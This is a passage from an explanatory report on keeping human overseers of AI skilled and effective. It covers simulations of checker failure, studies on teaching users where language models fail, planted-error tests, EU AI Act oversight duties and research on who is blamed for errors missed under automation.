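The organisation with the best checker stops routine practice altogether. This can be a reasonable decision, because averaged over a long history that includes failures of the checker, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. It is a bad decision if errors are most dangerous while the checker is down, or if an attacker can wait for the checker to fail.

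Retraining people after a failure takes time. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. It must start with a level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to avoid falling below 1 before then.

Accepting more false alarms is a quicker remedy. The organisation with the best checker would then catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%, but its reviewers would reject 20% of good work instead of 5%.

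All of these figures come from a simulation. The model assumes that reviewers make full use of both their own judgement and the checker's evidence, so it leaves out automation bias. When the checker is weak and the limits on false alarms are very strict, the main result can reverse, so that a better checker makes human skill more valuable. The model does explain how a well-run organisation could lose its ability to check without anyone becoming lazy.

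### Teaching people where a model fails

If an AI system makes certain kinds of error more often than others, trainers can teach people to expect them. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues had software search for such patterns and taught users the results. Afterwards, users were more accurate when classifying images with an image-recognition model, but not when answering exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

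Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, considered one possible reason, that people had learned when not to trust the model but could not answer the question themselves. They therefore repeated the experiment with a different measure. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again.

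Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average gain was large (an effect size of 0.88). The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

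Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a lesson to questions it did not fit. A reviewer who did this at work might wrongly expect the AI to fail and reject good output, or wrongly expect it to succeed and accept bad output. The experiment shows that people can learn to predict failures, but because nobody reviewed any answers, it did not measure either error or test whether people would catch more failures.

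The study also had no control group, and people saw the same questions twice. Predictions improved from 0% to 63% correct on questions that matched none of the taught failure patterns, so seeing the questions again or a general change in caution may account for part of the gain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who were probably more motivated than most employees.

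Stringham and colleagues also propose two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it, so a ratio of 0.5 means that one in three of these answers is wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, five patterns had an error ratio of at least 0.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one pattern did, and it covered 11.2% of the errors.

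A trainee could learn one pattern more easily than five, but would then be prepared for only about one in nine of GPT-4o's errors. Developers have since replaced both models. If later models also make fewer predictable errors, a course on typical failures will cover less and less of what reviewers need to catch, and each new model may require a new course.

### Planted errors and practice without the aid

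Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses several could take a break, change tasks or get more training. They also recommend teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping, to distinguish fluent answers from correct ones, and to regularly do their own work without AI.

Gan and Gan suggest a similar programme with three parts: a minimum amount of checking without the automated aid, regular tests on planted errors, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They base the structure on American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty.

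Both papers propose these measures without testing them on people who oversee AI. The case for planted errors rests largely on airport screening, and the case for exposing people to failures on the Berlin experiments. These results might not carry over to AI oversight. A screener looks for weapons in every bag, while an error in a legal summary could take almost any form. Becker's students improved only on the kind of target the researchers planted, so reviewers who often see planted calculation errors might still overlook an invented source.

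Planted errors are also useful for measuring reviewers' skill, because the organisation knows the right answers. Gan and Gan recommend including correct work in the test, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even with 100 errors and 100 correct items, an estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large to detect a small loss of skill in one person.

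The same test can show whether reviewers defer too much to an automated checker. Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 1.65 without the checker, and the checker has a d′ of 2.5 on its own. If the two are independent and reviewers use the checker well, their combined d′ should be the square root of 1.65² + 2.5², or about 3.0. A combined d′ of 2.6 would mean either that the two tend to miss the same errors or that reviewers are neglecting their own evidence. Training could help with the second problem but not much with the first.

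Gan and Gan propose a way to test whether using a checker erodes skill. Teams would start using the checker in random order, and everyone would be tested repeatedly without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training to replace lost practice. This design could distinguish lost skill from changes in the work, which the colonoscopy study could not do.

### What the EU AI Act requires

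The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment and education. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override it, and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

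These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date it took effect. The original deadline for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sets out the new dates:

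| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 imposes a separate duty, which already applies and is not limited to high-risk systems. It concerns "AI literacy", the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. Before the amendment, organisations had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they must still take measures to support employees' AI literacy but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. An organisation could therefore comply by offering a reasonable course, even if some employees learned little from it.

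Article 26 will be more demanding, because it requires the particular people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how an organisation should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work, or how to check that overseers would be competent when an automated component is unavailable. An auditor might accept a certificate from the first week of the job, which would not show how skilled the overseer is two years later.

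The reference to automation bias is similarly weak if organisations assume that a warning is enough to make people aware of it. Most of the Berlin students who received only a warning missed the diagnostic aid's first failure, and the programmers missed most silent defects despite being warned about the automatic checks. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, which predates the amendment, advises that organisations using high-risk systems need fuller training for their context and should not rely on user manuals.

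### Who gets the blame for a missed error

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a dairy in Israel where an alert tells the control-room operator that a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor in one of the 30 containers short-circuits and triggers the alert while the container is full. If the operator believes the alert and flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk.

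The researchers calculated what a rational operator should do. An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the container really is empty in 99.775% of cases. Going to look delays production, at an average cost of 750 shekels if the container is empty, while flushing a container that still has milk in it costs 5,040. The expected costs for a suspicious operator are therefore:

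- **Going to look:** 0.99775 × 750, or about 748 shekels.
- **Flushing at once:** 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels.

The operator should follow every alert. Douer and colleagues measure responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the alert is known:

responsibility = H(action | alert) / H(action)

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. An operator who ignores the alerts scores 1, and one who always follows them scores 0, because the alert alone determines what happens. By this measure, the ideal operator at the dairy has no responsibility for the lost milk.

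Staff at the dairy disagreed about a case the researchers described, in which an operator followed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct and that the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all thought the operator had acted wrongly and bore most or all of the responsibility.

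The supervisor blamed the operator because the operator could have asked for advice. In the story, the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, so a call would have saved the milk. But the 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day, and the expected loss from false alerts averages only about 1.3 shekels per alert, so calling each time would be worthwhile only if a call cost less than that. A display showing when someone last filled each container would be a better remedy than blaming the operator.

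Five people at one factory are too few to show how managers judge operators in general, but a laboratory experiment gives the finding some support. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 60 students worked in pairs, one inspecting simulated factory products with an automated aid while the other watched. Overall, the two gave similar ratings of the inspector's share of responsibility. But the observers gave too little weight to how capable the aid was, and the inspectors tended to blame bad outcomes on the aid more than on their own limits. People also judge drivers harshly, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022).

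A duty to train overseers could make such blame more likely. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. If an employer gives reviewers 15 seconds per item and a course on automation bias, it can point to the course when they miss something. The reviewer then looks careless, although nobody could have done the job properly in that time. Mitchell and colleagues likewise object that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it.

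This is a good objection to relying on training alone, but not to requiring training. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own state, and the motivation to do the job properly. More time would not help a reviewer who does not understand the code. In the programming experiment, beginners had the same tools as the advanced participants but caught far fewer defects. Article 26 covers some of these conditions by requiring authority as well as competence and training.

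Murray and Vargas argue that blame for a lapse presupposes that the person had the capacity to think of the relevant thing. Before disciplining a reviewer, an organisation could check this by planting the same kind of error in work given to other trained reviewers with the same tools and deadline. If most of them also missed it, the organisation would need to change the task. If most caught it, more training for that reviewer might be reasonable.
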